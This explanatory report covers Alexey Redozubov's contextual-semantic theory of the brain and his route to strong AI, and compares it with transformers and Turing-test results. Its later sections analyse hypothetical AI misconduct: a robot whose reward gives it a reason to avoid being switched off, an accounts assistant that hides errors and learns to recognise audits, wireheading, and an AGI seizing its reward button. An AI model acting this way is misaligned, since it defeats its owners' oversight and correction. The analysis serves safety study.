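# Alexey Redozubov on strong AI: prospects, timelines and dangers

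## Who is Alexey Redozubov, and what does "strong AI" mean in this work?

Alexey Redozubov is a researcher and lecturer who models how the brain processes information and wants to use these models to build strong AI, meaning a machine with general, human-like thinking. English-language researchers usually call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Redozubov publishes mostly in Russian, in articles and video lectures, and lists True Brain Computing, a Moscow project, as an affiliation. Redozubov's full biography on the speaker page of Underline, a company that hosts recordings of academic conferences, is "Mathematic Neurophysiologist AI researcher and developer".

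The work is based on one theory, which Redozubov calls the contextual-semantic model. In this model, incoming information has no meaning of its own. The brain interprets it in many ways at once, compares each interpretation with memory, and takes the one that fits as the meaning. Redozubov regards a machine built on this plan as the best route to strong AI, so these views on AI depend on a contested theory of the brain.

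### The public work

Redozubov reaches a general audience through articles on Habr, a Russian site where programmers and engineers publish, and through lectures on YouTube. One lecture series, "Logic of consciousness", has at least fourteen parts. In Part 14, Redozubov goes well beyond neuroscience and supposes that the laws of physics came out of an evolution of universes, and that quantum rules keep the world finite and therefore computable. The brain model does not depend on these ideas.

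The technical papers are narrower. In *Pattern-wave model of brain function*, Redozubov (2014) proposed a way for neurons to detect and remember patterns of activity around them, using signalling chemicals that leak out of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The paper covers neural tissue and computer simulations of it, and its stated aims don't include strong AI.

Redozubov does connect the brain to AI in "The Meaning of Things as a Concept in a Strong AI Architecture", a paper he wrote with Dmitry Klepikov, also of True Brain Computing. It appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the conference volume edited by Goertzel, Panov and colleagues (2020). Underline's recording of the talk, *The meaning of things as a concept of strong AI architecture* (2020), dates from 24 June of that year. Redozubov and Klepikov set out an architecture and recommend building strong AI from it. They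 don't say when strong AI will arrive or discuss its dangers.

There is therefore a good deal in English on how a brain-like machine might work, but much less on what it would do to the world. Most of Redozubov's more general discussion is in his Russian lectures and articles.

### What counts as strong AI

Redozubov's clearest definition of strong AI comes from his Habr article *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*. He uses "artificial intelligence" for any computer activity that imitates human intelligence, and "strong AI" only for systems claimed to have something universal, similar to the way a person thinks. The English version of the article is undated, but it mentions GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so Redozubov cannot have written it before then.

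Redozubov concedes that nobody has an exact definition of strong AI and offers the Turing test as the best one available. In his version, a person questions two hidden parties, a human and a computer, and has to work out from their answers which is which. The computer's task is to mislead the person into choosing wrongly. If the person admits they can't tell the two apart, the computer has reached the level of strong AI.

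Redozubov adds that an ordinary AI can be many times better than people in some area, such as chess, Go or the strategy game StarCraft, without being strong. Strong AI requires breadth, so a program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is still narrow AI.

The test is an imprecise measure because Redozubov's wording sets no time limit, pass mark or requirements for the judge. Each of these affects how hard the test is. A five-minute chat with a stranger is much easier to pass than a week of questions from a specialist who knows how such programs fail. The test also covers only conversation, not the machine's internal workings.

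In their 2020 paper, Redozubov and Klepikov ask what "human-like" should mean and answer by comparing neural networks with the brain, both in their wiring and in the way they learn. This standard and the Turing test can give different results, since a program with nothing resembling a cortex could fool a judge and a faithful model of the cortex might fail to. The fairest reading is that Redozubov uses the Turing test to define when strong AI has been achieved and recommends modelling the brain as the way to achieve it. On that reading, whether today's systems qualify depends on how they converse, not on how they were designed.

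The Habr article is a weak basis for attributing firm predictions to Redozubov, although its opening definition of strong AI is fairly sober. Despite the "end of the world" in its title, the article closes by introducing a video about how our ancestors saw meaning and definition, and what hints they left. Redozubov expects many viewers to find this crazy and says the video is a deliberate provocation, meant to arouse curiosity and not to prove anything.

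### The contextual-semantic model

The model starts from an old problem in philosophy. People usually define a thing by listing its features, but a thing also seems to have an essence that no list of outward signs captures. Redozubov and Klepikov trace this difficulty back to Socrates, Plato and Aristotle. In practice, tens of thousands of things can each appear in a huge variety of forms, and a system that has to learn every form separately runs into a combinatorial explosion, with more cases than it could ever see or store. It can't safely discard features to save room either, because a detail that looks negligible may be needed to tell two things apart, as the small tail on a "Q" distinguishes it from an "O".

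Redozubov's solution is to store a thing once and learn how appearances change. He bases this on the minicolumn, a narrow vertical cylinder of neurons in the cerebral cortex. Redozubov and Klepikov describe it as about 50 micrometres (a twentieth of a millimetre) in diameter, with about a hundred neurons that are densely connected vertically and much more sparsely connected to neighbouring minicolumns. In the model, each minicolumn is a small computer, a "context processor", that handles one context. A context is a set of rules for turning incoming information into one possible interpretation.

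The processing runs as follows:

1. The same information, I, goes to all the minicolumns in a zone of the cortex.
2. Each minicolumn N applies the rules of its own context and produces an interpretation, I′N.
3. Each minicolumn compares its interpretation with its own copy of the zone's memory.
4. Where an interpretation resembles something in memory, that context is probably a suitable one, and the interpretation is the meaning of the information.

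The information may have a match in several contexts, in which case it has several meanings. If the brain needs only one, Redozubov and Klepikov suggest that it picks at random, with some meanings more likely to be picked than others.

Redozubov and Klepikov use the eye to explain how the brain could also learn the rules. The eye constantly makes tiny jumps, called microsaccades. Just before and just after a jump, the brain receives nearly the same image in two positions, along with a signal that encodes the movement. By repeatedly pairing the movement with the change in the image, it can learn the rule for that shift. In a convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images, the designers build this rule in because they know from geometry that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Redozubov claims that a brain can learn such rules by observation, whether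 for vision, sound or any other information.

*Formalization of the meaning. Part 1*, a paper that uses the same vocabulary but names no author in its abstract, explains the idea more intuitively. It treats a context as a point of view that belongs to a concept and changes how the surrounding world is described. A phenomenon is present if looking at the world from its point of view produces an adequate interpretation. This reverses the usual order, in which a system first checks for features and then decides what it is looking at.

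### A worked example

Here is an example of the steps, invented for this report rather than taken from Redozubov. Suppose the input is the letters KHOOR. Each of 26 contexts shifts every letter back by a different number of places in the alphabet, from 0 to 25. Memory holds a list of English words.

| Context (places shifted back) | Interpretation of KHOOR | Match in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | KHOOR | none |
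| 1 | JGNNQ | none |
| 2 | IFMMP | none |
| 3 | HELLO | HELLO |
| 4 | GDKKN | none |
| 5 to 25 | 21 other strings | none |

Only a shift of three produces a word in the system's memory, so the system can identify both the word, HELLO, and the right way to read this message, "three back". The five letters alone are not enough to determine either.

Ambiguity arises just as easily. The letters FROG match memory as they stand, but also when a shift of three turns them into COLD. The right reading depends on context, such as the shift that worked for the surrounding words.

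The example also shows how the model is supposed to learn from less experience. Suppose the system has met HELLO only once, in plain text, and now receives OLSSV for the first time. The context for a shift of seven turns it into HELLO and finds the match. Redozubov and Klepikov claim that the brain, too, can recognise a phenomenon in every context once it has detected it in one. Learning every coded form of 10,000 words separately would take 260,000 lessons, whereas this system needs to learn only the 10,000 words and 26 rules. It doesn't save storage, however, since each context still keeps its own copy of the word list.

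Redozubov and Klepikov explain that duplication by comparing it to codebreaking. When Alan Turing's machines attacked the German Enigma cipher, each processor that tried a setting needed its own memory to check whether the expected words had appeared. Ordinary computer memory returns whatever is stored at a given address. In what they call active memory, the system instead presents an interpretation to the whole memory, and whichever part holds a match responds.

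### How established the model is

Some of this is ordinary neuroscience. Neurons in the cortex do form vertical groups, neighbouring groups tend to respond to similar things, and signalling chemicals do leak beyond the synapse. But neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the minicolumn is a unit of computation at all. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle held that the column is the brain's main structural unit for processing information, and Redozubov and Klepikov themselves describe this view as a hypothesis.

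The context processor goes further than Mountcastle's proposal. Researchers who treat the minicolumn as a module often have it recognise one thing in many forms, an idea that Redozubov and Klepikov compare to the capsule networks of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In their own model, each minicolumn does roughly the opposite and interprets everything it receives in one context. They cite modelling to support their statement that each minicolumn is an independent computer, and the reference is to a page of programs from Redozubov's own "Logic of Thinking" project. None of their 31 references is a test of the complete model by an outside laboratory. Acceptance at the conference is also modest evidence, because Goertzel and colleagues report that it accepted 22 long papers and 17 posters from 60 submissions, and the reviewers were mostly AI specialists.

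The proposal departs furthest from the mainstream on memory, which the mainstream view holds is stored mostly through lasting changes in the strength of synapses. Redozubov and Klepikov place memory in clusters of receptors on the surface of the neuron, an idea they credit to the researcher Radchenko. Each cluster responds to a particular combination of chemicals. They estimate that one minicolumn can hold about a gigabyte, enough for a three-thousand-book diary of a whole life, and that every minicolumn in a zone holds the same complete copy.

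The 2014 paper has the most detailed argument that something like this is physically possible. Redozubov considers one neuron with about 650 others around it and supposes that ten of those fire together as a signal. Chemicals from about fifteen sources reach any given spot on the neuron's branches. With those figures, almost every neuron has at least one spot where the outputs of three of the ten active neurons meet, and about 1.6% of neurons have a spot where five meet. In a group of 650, roughly ten neurons would therefore have a place where a receptor cluster could detect that one signal. The calculation depends on a rough guess about the density of sources, and it shows that the tissue could store patterns in this way but doesn't show that it does.

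The gigabyte figure is harder to accept. Redozubov's 2014 paper uses an average of 8,000 synapses per neuron, which gives a hundred neurons about 800,000 synapses. A gigabyte spread over those is about 10,000 bits per synapse, far more than the strength of a single connection could plausibly encode. The receptor clusters would have to store nearly all of it, and nobody has measured them doing so.

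Redozubov and Klepikov also appeal to the experiments of the psychologist Karl Lashley, who searched for the part of the brain that holds memories and did not find it. They reason, correctly, that if every minicolumn has a full copy of a memory, no single cut can remove it. But a network that spreads each memory thinly across many synapses would also survive local damage, without any copies, so Lashley's result fits both accounts.

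## How close does Redozubov think strong AI is, and what is said to be missing?

There is no known dated forecast of strong AI by Redozubov in English. He gives no year, range or probability in his English-language papers of 2014, 2017 and 2020. In the Habr article, he introduces himself as someone engaged in creating strong AI, so he evidently thinks it possible, but this doesn't show how long he expects it to take. The Russian lectures may well contain a forecast.

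The closest Redozubov comes to a prediction is a conditional claim he made with Klepikov in 2020, that using their approach "will allow creating a strong AI or AGI". They gave no deadline, and their confidence in the approach does not imply one.

*Formalization of the meaning. Part 1* (2021), the first of three parts, has the more ambitious aim of showing that strong AI *needs* the contextual-semantic paradigm. Strong AI built on any other design would refute this claim, though not the weaker claim that the paradigm is sufficient. Most developments in AI since 2020 bear on the stronger claim.

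### The argument for a different design

The case in the 2020 and 2021 papers comes down to four steps, though the numbering is not Redozubov's:

1. Mainstream AI rests on ideas about the brain that are more than half a century old, and it succeeds because enormous computing power is available.
2. It treats a concept as a set of characteristic features.
3. Human concepts get their meaning from context.
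4. Strong AI therefore needs a design that interprets information in contexts.

The history is roughly right. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their mathematical neuron in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early learning network, in the late 1950s. But an idea's age is not evidence against it, and Redozubov's own starting point, the cortical column, is about as old, since Mountcastle described it in 1957. The history also leaves out newer ideas that draw little on neuroscience, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The remark about computing power is a stronger objection, because a method that works only at enormous scale is probably a poor model of the brain, though it could still produce strong AI.

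According to *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1*, people define basic mathematical concepts and many philosophical ones by listing features, and numerous attempts at strong AI do the same. A feature list works for a triangle but works badly for a chair, because a beanbag has no legs and no back. The complaint about feature lists fits older AI programs whose designers wrote the lists by hand. It fits neural networks less well, since they learn their own features, often thousands of overlapping ones that nobody could write down as a definition.

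Morzhakov and Redozubov (2017), in *An Artificial Neural Network Architecture Based on Context Transformations in Cortical Minicolumns*, offer everyday evidence that context matters. They argue that humour depends on an unexpected change of context, and that even delusions are possible because people can find a context in which they make sense. Few people who study language would dispute that context helps to fix meaning. A thinking machine must cope with context somehow, but it doesn't follow that it needs a separate processor and a separate copy of memory for each context, as they conclude.

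Morzhakov and Redozubov also object on practical grounds that artificial networks need more examples than people do. A convolutional network already allows for changes of position, and a recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step, allows for changes of timing, but position and time are only two contexts. They say that a convolutional network can't predict how an object will look when rotated unless its training data included that object rotated, and that a recurrent network can't pick out a process running at half speed unless its training data included one.

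They add that the cortex is very uniform, whereas AI in 2017 used completely different methods for images, sound and text. They conclude that one new principle should cover all three. Engineers now use transformers for all three, which goes a long way towards this without any minicolumns.

### A test on handwritten digits

Morzhakov and Redozubov tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit. Their system worked like this:

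1. An autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze its input into a short code and then rebuild it, reduced each image of 28 by 28 pixels to 32 numbers.
2. Each of 405 small networks, standing in for 405 minicolumns, turned that code into the code for the same image after one particular change. The changes combined 9 shifts, 9 sizes and 5 rotations (9 × 9 × 5 = 405).
3. One shared set of pattern detectors examined all 405 codes, and the system kept each detector's strongest response.
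4. A final layer used those responses to choose among the ten digits.

| Training images | System | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Minicolumn system | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | Convolutional network | 95.3% |
| 1,000, plus altered copies | Convolutional network | 96.2% |
| 60,000 | Minicolumn system | 99.1% |

The minicolumn system beat the convolutional network until that network also trained on altered copies of the digits. Morzhakov and Redozubov acknowledge that this second comparison is fairer, because their 405 networks had already learned from shifted, resized and rotated images. The remaining gap of 0.2 points is 20 images out of 10,000, about what chance would produce. With all 60,000 training images, they report 99.1% accuracy, which they say is worse than convolutional networks achieve. They suspect that the autoencoder loses too much detail.

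So the design roughly matched a simple standard network on an easy task. The experiment doesn't show that the design needs fewer examples, which was the reason for trying it. Morzhakov and Redozubov write that "one shot learning", meaning learning from a single example, becomes possible, but their smallest training set had about a hundred examples of each digit. They don't say how many MNIST images the autoencoder learned from. If it was more than the 1,000, the table understates how much data the system was trained on.

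A side result is more encouraging. When given a triangle, a shape that was not in the training set, the 405 networks produced shifted, resized and rotated triangles. The evidence is one picture, not a measured score, but it matches the theory's prediction that a rule for rotation should work on unfamiliar shapes.

Recognizing digits is still far from thinking. The researchers chose the 405 changes themselves, whereas, according to the theory, a brain discovers its own rules. Geometry is also the easy case, because anyone can list the ways to move a flat image, but nobody has a list of the contexts that can change the meaning of a sentence. The number of networks also grows quickly, and adding five levels of slant to the digits would raise it from 405 to 2,025. Morzhakov and Redozubov suggest that patterns found in one zone of the cortex could act as contexts for another, which "may give clues"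 to abstract thinking in AI, but they did not test this.

### What later researchers kept

Kashitsyn and Shabanov (2025) base *Discrete approach to machine learning* mainly on Redozubov's work. They use his method of encoding information as sparse bit vectors, which are long rows of zeros with a few ones. Each concept is represented by a combination of bits, and a single bit has no meaning on its own. A row of 128 bits with 12 ones allows about 2.37 × 10¹⁶ combinations, and similar things get similar combinations.

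Their program then arranges the codes on a flat grid. It picks pairs of codes and swaps them when the swap brings similar codes closer together, until related items form clusters. Detectors over the grid respond to the clusters, and their responses make up a new code that describes where an item belongs. The resulting map resembles the "pinwheels" that neuroscientists see in the visual cortex, where neurons that respond most strongly to different line angles sit around a common centre. Kashitsyn and Shabanov make only a "cautious assumption" that the resemblance is more than superficial.

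Kashitsyn and Shabanov tested whether the algorithm worked on different kinds of data by trying it on the forms of Russian and English words and on protein markers in images of human tissue. It broadly worked on both. In the tissue data, where each point had 13 measurements, the algorithm put two markers of cell division, Ki67 and PCNA, in the same cluster, as biologists would expect. It also produced some false positives, and they claim no scientific significance for the tissue results.

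This is progress on encoding, but not on the processing of meaning through context, the part of the theory that matters most for strong AI. Kashitsyn and Shabanov leave that to future papers, and they list comparative analysis under further research. They also replaced parts of Redozubov's work. They implemented his algorithm for locating activity on the map but later abandoned it, and they found that his random method of building codes worked but had trouble balancing sensitivity against density. Although they are on his side, they also say that many of his concepts have never been properly formalized in scientific articles, so their sources are hard to trace.

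### Language models and the Turing test

Redozubov mentions GPT-3 in the Habr article, but his verdict on it is missing from the English version. No comments from him on ChatGPT or any later system have been found in English either.

Kashitsyn and Shabanov criticise today's models, though Redozubov may not share their opinions. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, and two closely related words can be split into very different tokens. They say the model then has to learn the relation between the words separately for each form, which takes trillions of tokens of training text. They also think that predicting one token at a time causes confabulation, in which a model makes up a plausible fact when it lacks the answer. They expect their own design to resist this, but they have not yet built the part that would handle meaning.

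The Turing test is a more direct check, since Redozubov calls it the best criterion available. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the arrangement he describes, with one judge, one hidden person and one hidden machine. The judge exchanged text messages with both at once for up to five minutes, then had to say which was human. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games.

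Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The percentages show how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
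|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5, with its persona, much more often than that. Redozubov says a machine reaches strong AI when people can't tell it from a human. By that wording, GPT-4.5 had qualified by March 2025, though it was an ordinary large language model whose design wasn't based on minicolumns.

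The table also gives good reasons to doubt the criterion. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model, and a few lines about slang and shyness can't have given it general intelligence. ELIZA scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so the test measured how well a machine could pass for a casual stranger. Judges did best when they said something strange or tried a known trick, such as telling the machine to ignore its instructions, but they seldom did either.

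### Beyond conversation

Mathematics is a harder test of AI than casual conversation. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That score was enough for a gold medal.

General-purpose models of this kind don't fit Redozubov's picture of narrow AI, since they can converse and write software as well as prove theorems. Mathematics is a favourable case for them, however, because a proof is either valid or not, and a system can try many approaches until one works. There is no equally clear test for which result in a report is the important one.

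### Could Redozubov reply that the models don't understand?

A defender of Redozubov could say that five minutes of small talk is a weak test, and that good performance of any kind need not show understanding. Redozubov is not known to have made this reply, but it has some support in his work. He wants a machine to find meaning, which in his theory requires a particular process inside the machine. A defender could add that people learn to talk from far less language than the trillions of tokens used to train models. But the defender would then have to stop using the Turing test as the definition of strong AI, since it is based only on the machine's answers.

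The trouble with this reply is that language models interpret words by context as well. Take the word "bank" in "the boat drifted to the bank" and "the loan came from the bank". A transformer starts with the same list of numbers for "bank" in both sentences. It then compares "bank" with the earlier words, gives each a weight according to how well it matches, and adds in information from those words in proportion:

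new code for "bank" = old code + (0.6 × "boat") + (0.3 × "drifted") + (0.1 × the rest)

The weights here are made up, and a real model also transforms each code before adding it. In the other sentence, most of the weight might go to "loan", so the two codes for "bank" become less alike. The model repeats this through many layers. Within each layer it makes several comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned rule.

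Baryshnikov (2025), in *Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI*, likewise describes transformers as using contextual embeddings, codes of this kind, to model meaning. But he finds sentences about what someone believes, wants or knows particularly challenging for language models. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, yet it doesn't follow that she believes Clark Kent can fly. To get this right, a model has to keep track of how Lois sees the world.

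Transformers and Redozubov's minicolumns both put the same information through several learned rules at once. A transformer then blends the results, while Redozubov's model compares each complete interpretation with memory and keeps the one that fits. That difference might matter for learning from few examples, or for detecting when no interpretation fits and the system should answer "I don't know".

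The success of language models makes it much harder to argue that strong AI needs Redozubov's design, but it doesn't show that the design would fail. To find out, someone would have to train a contextual-semantic system and a transformer on the same modest amount of text and compare them. Neither the 2017 experiment nor the 2025 follow-up did this.

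## Does Redozubov think strong AI is dangerous, and how would it be motivated or controlled?

Redozubov has made no known statement in English on whether strong AI would be dangerous, what it would do to jobs, whether people could lose control of it, or how criminals and governments might misuse it. These questions don't appear in his 2014 and 2020 papers or in the abstract of *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1* from 2021.

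This is weak evidence about what he thinks, because a paper on receptors would not normally discuss unemployment, and his Russian lectures cover much more ground. His work does cover what would drive a brain-like machine to act, which matters for whether anyone could control it.

### "The end of the world"

Nothing in the opening or ending of the Habr article *Brain, meaning and the end of the world* suggests that its title is a warning about AI, though it sounds like one. Redozubov begins by promising the basics of the contextual-semantic model and recent research that shows it from "a new, unexpected side". He ends with the video about our ancestors.

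The English copy is missing most of the text in between, so it doesn't explain the phrase. The only years left in the body are 1932, 1938 and 1939, which fits an account of the past better than a forecast. The title may refer to old beliefs about the end of the world, but that is a guess. The title isn't evidence that Redozubov expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

### What would make the machine act

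Redozubov and Klepikov wrote in 2020 that behaviour "is a result of modeling of possible situations". A machine built this way would imagine the possible outcomes of each action open to it, and would need a way to rank them in order to choose.

Their reference list suggests one. It includes *Adaptive critic designs*, a 1997 paper by Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch about systems with two main parts. An actor picks the actions, and a critic learns to predict how well things will go afterwards. Some versions add a model that predicts the next situation, which is close to what Redozubov and Klepikov describe. In its simplest form, the critic learns to satisfy this equation:

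J(now) = U(now) + γ × J(next)

U is the value of the present moment, according to a rule the engineer writes. J is the critic's estimate of the total value from a given moment onwards. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take an imaginary delivery robot with a nearly flat battery and a γ of 0.9. Its engineer rewards it only for deliveries.

| Action | U now | J next | Total |
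|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one parcel, then run flat | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recharge first | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The robot recharges its battery even though nobody gave it a motive to do so. It learned that motive because a charged battery leads to more deliveries.

The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. If a person comes to switch the robot off for good, cooperating is worth 0 points and slipping away is worth 9, so a robot whose model of the world includes the switch has a reason to avoid it. The engineer could make the robot indifferent by awarding 9 points for accepting shutdown. But at 10 points it would have a reason to get itself switched off, and the award needed to keep it indifferent changes whenever the robot's prospects do. Redozubov is not known to have discussed this problem.

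His earlier work has even less on motivation. Redozubov (2014), in *Pattern-wave model of brain function. Mechanisms of information processing*, lists a "reinforcement learning procedure", a way of learning from reward, among the mechanisms that his simulated networks "quite naturally realized", but he never describes it. In the learning rule he does describe, a quiet neuron near a burst of activity has a small chance of firing at random. It then stores which neighbours were active and whether it fired. When the same neighbours become active again, it repeats what it did the first time.

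None of those steps depends on whether the result was good or bad for the animal. Redozubov mentions repetition as a factor in making such memories last, but not pleasure, pain or fear. Any reward would have to come from outside this mechanism.

A fuller account may exist in Russian. Redozubov's books include *Логика эмоций* ("The logic of emotions") and *Мозг напрокат* (roughly, "A brain for hire"), but there is no known reliable English account of either book.

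### Having motives, choosing them and staying safe

Even if a brain-like machine would have motives, it doesn't follow that its designers could make it safe. Getting from one to the other involves three separate claims, which Redozubov's known work in English supports to very different degrees.

| Claim | Redozubov's position |
|---|---|
| A brain-like mind would have motives | Implied by his 2020 account of behaviour |
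| Its designers could choose those motives | Not stated, though adaptive critics suggest a method |
| The chosen motives would keep it safe | No known statement |

A system that only recognises things doesn't need motives. For example, the digit reader that Morzhakov and Redozubov built in 2017 identified digits without preferring one to another. But if a machine acts by comparing imagined futures, the way it ranks them serves as its motive, whether or not it feels anything.

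Designers of an adaptive critic choose the reward, since they write the rule for U. They have less control over what the machine learns to pursue, as the robot's interest in its battery shows. Copying a brain wouldn't automatically let them choose the rewards, because evolution set those and nobody has a full list of them.

Someone sympathetic to Redozubov might argue, with some justification, that a machine that grasps meaning would be safer than one that follows orders literally. *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1* says that knowing how descriptions change between contexts makes it possible to model different points of view. A machine that could do this might work out what its owner meant by a badly worded instruction. But the same skill can also be used for harm, since a con artist needs to see things from the victim's point of view.

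### A machine rewarded for human approval

Suppose a business owner has an AI assistant that corrects errors in the accounts. After each job, the owner looks at the result and presses "approve" if it seems right. The assistant gets one point for each approval. Out of 100 jobs, it can fix the error in 80 but not in the other 20.

| Assistant | The 80 it can fix | The 20 it can't fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
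| Honest | Fixes them: 80 | Admits it: 0 | 80 |
| Manipulative | Fixes them: 80 | Hides the error: 20 | 100 |

On the first 80 jobs, the two assistants do the same things and get the same reward, so nobody could tell from the reward which one wants to help and which only wants approval. On the other 20, the manipulative assistant gets more reward, so further training would push the honest one towards hiding errors too.

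The owner could respond with audits. Suppose an accountant checks one job in four, and the assistant loses five points for each hidden error the accountant finds. Of the 20 hidden errors, 15 go undetected and earn the assistant 15 points, but it loses 25 points for the other five. The manipulative assistant now finishes with 70 points, fewer than it would have scored by being honest.

This works only while the assistant can't tell which jobs the accountant will check. If it can, it will admit to the five errors in those jobs, hide the other 15, and finish with 95 points and a spotless audit record. The audit is still worth having, but a good record could mean either that the assistant is honest or that it has learned to recognise an audit.

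Redozubov's own theory can describe this difficulty, though he is not known to have used it for this. A press of the "approve" button has two meanings, "the owner's accounts are right" and "the owner thinks the accounts are right". The signal alone doesn't determine which one the assistant learns to pursue.

A machine might also bypass its owner and stimulate its own reward directly, which is called wireheading. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-edited the volume containing Redozubov's 2020 paper, illustrates this with a rat that stimulates its own brain. The assistant's equivalent would be to write "approved" in its own log. That is easier to catch than manipulation, because the log would no longer match the owner's memory, whereas a manipulated owner would remember pressing the button.

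### Could engineers look inside?

If we can't tell the two assistants apart by their rewards and behaviour, it makes sense to examine their internal workings. Redozubov's 2014 model might help with this, although he presents it as a theory of the brain, not as a safety measure.

In that model, each small pattern of activity sends a wave with its own unique pattern across the cortex. Redozubov found in simulation that two waves can pass through each other without changing. He concludes that an observer with a dictionary of the patterns can tell from a passing wave which concepts are active. He also suggests that a bundle of about a thousand fibres, attached to a patch of cortex about 200 micrometres across, could carry all this information to another zone. An engineer who built a machine on the same plan might therefore be able to see which concepts are active in it by monitoring one small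 patch.

A single neuron would make a less reliable detector than the paper suggests. Suppose that it recognises a signal when five of the 15 sources around one spot are active, and that the dictionary has 10,000 signals. The paper's table puts the chance that at least one other signal would also set it off at about two in a hundred million. But the formula printed with the table gives a very different answer. For any one other signal, the chance is about 0.000016, so for all of them it is:

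1 − (1 − 0.000016)^9,999 ≈ 0.15

That is 15%, but a monitor could use more than one neuron. If two such detectors were independent, the chance that some wrong signal would set off both would be about three in a million.

The dictionary is a bigger problem because the wave patterns start out random, so engineers would have to compile a new one for each machine. Redozubov also expects each zone to form its own concepts through experience, and these would have no entries until someone worked out what they meant. Crowding can also cause errors. When too many signals spread at once in his simulation, false responses multiply until the network excites itself, which he compares to an epileptic attack.

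Even a perfect reading might not show whether the assistant was honest or manipulative, because "approval" would be active in both cases. The engineer would need to catch something more specific, such as "the owner won't notice", and know what it looked like.

### Steven Byrnes on brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also starts from the brain but pays more attention to where its rewards come from. In his 2022 series of posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns about the world almost from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds inborn drives such as hunger, pain and the social instincts, and produces the rewards that shape what a person comes to want.

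Neuroscientists dispute how blank the cortex is at birth, so this division is open to challenge. If it is roughly right, Redozubov's theory mostly describes the learning subsystem, and it could be correct about every minicolumn without settling what would motivate a machine built from them.

Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward rule that would give a brain-like AGI safe motives. In April 2025 he applied this to a proposal by AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards that users can adjust through feedback. Byrnes objected that such an agent would learn to care about the feedback rather than the users, and would deceive people when that worked better. In *Reward button alignment*, from May 2025, he considers an AGI whose reward comes from a physical button. It would do useful work for whoever controlled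 the button, but would also have a reason to seize the button once it could.

Approval seems to work differently in people. In a November 2025 post, Byrnes argues that people find approval innately rewarding, and that merely imagining it can trigger the reward. Someone may feel proud of an honest decision because a friend would admire it, even if the friend never finds out. The accounts assistant earns a point only when the owner presses the button, so imagining approval would not reward it.

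Byrnes also expects AGI to come from a new, brain-like design that needs far less computing power than today's large models. In June 2025 he argued that such a design could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research. Redozubov and Klepikov complain about mainstream AI's reliance on computing power, which suggests that they would like a design of this kind. If they developed one, a small group might be able to build strong AI without a large data centre, and a government that watched only large data centres could miss it. This danger is an inference from their work, and they are not known to have discussed it.

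The best reply to Byrnes is that people show the problem can be solved. Human brains learn from reward, yet most people don't betray their friends whenever they could get away with it. So some reward system must be able to produce reasonably decent motives, and engineers could try to copy it. Redozubov's general approach of modelling the brain would fit this plan well if it covered the drives as well as the cortex.

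Byrnes takes this possibility seriously and studies human social instincts partly for that reason. The reply gives good grounds to think safe motives are possible, but it doesn't provide the reward rule. Human drives also developed in creatures that grow up among others of similar strength and depend on them for years. Some people become cruel anyway, and many behave worse when they gain power over others. An AGI with the same drives might have no childhood and no equals, and nobody has tested how the drives would work in that position.
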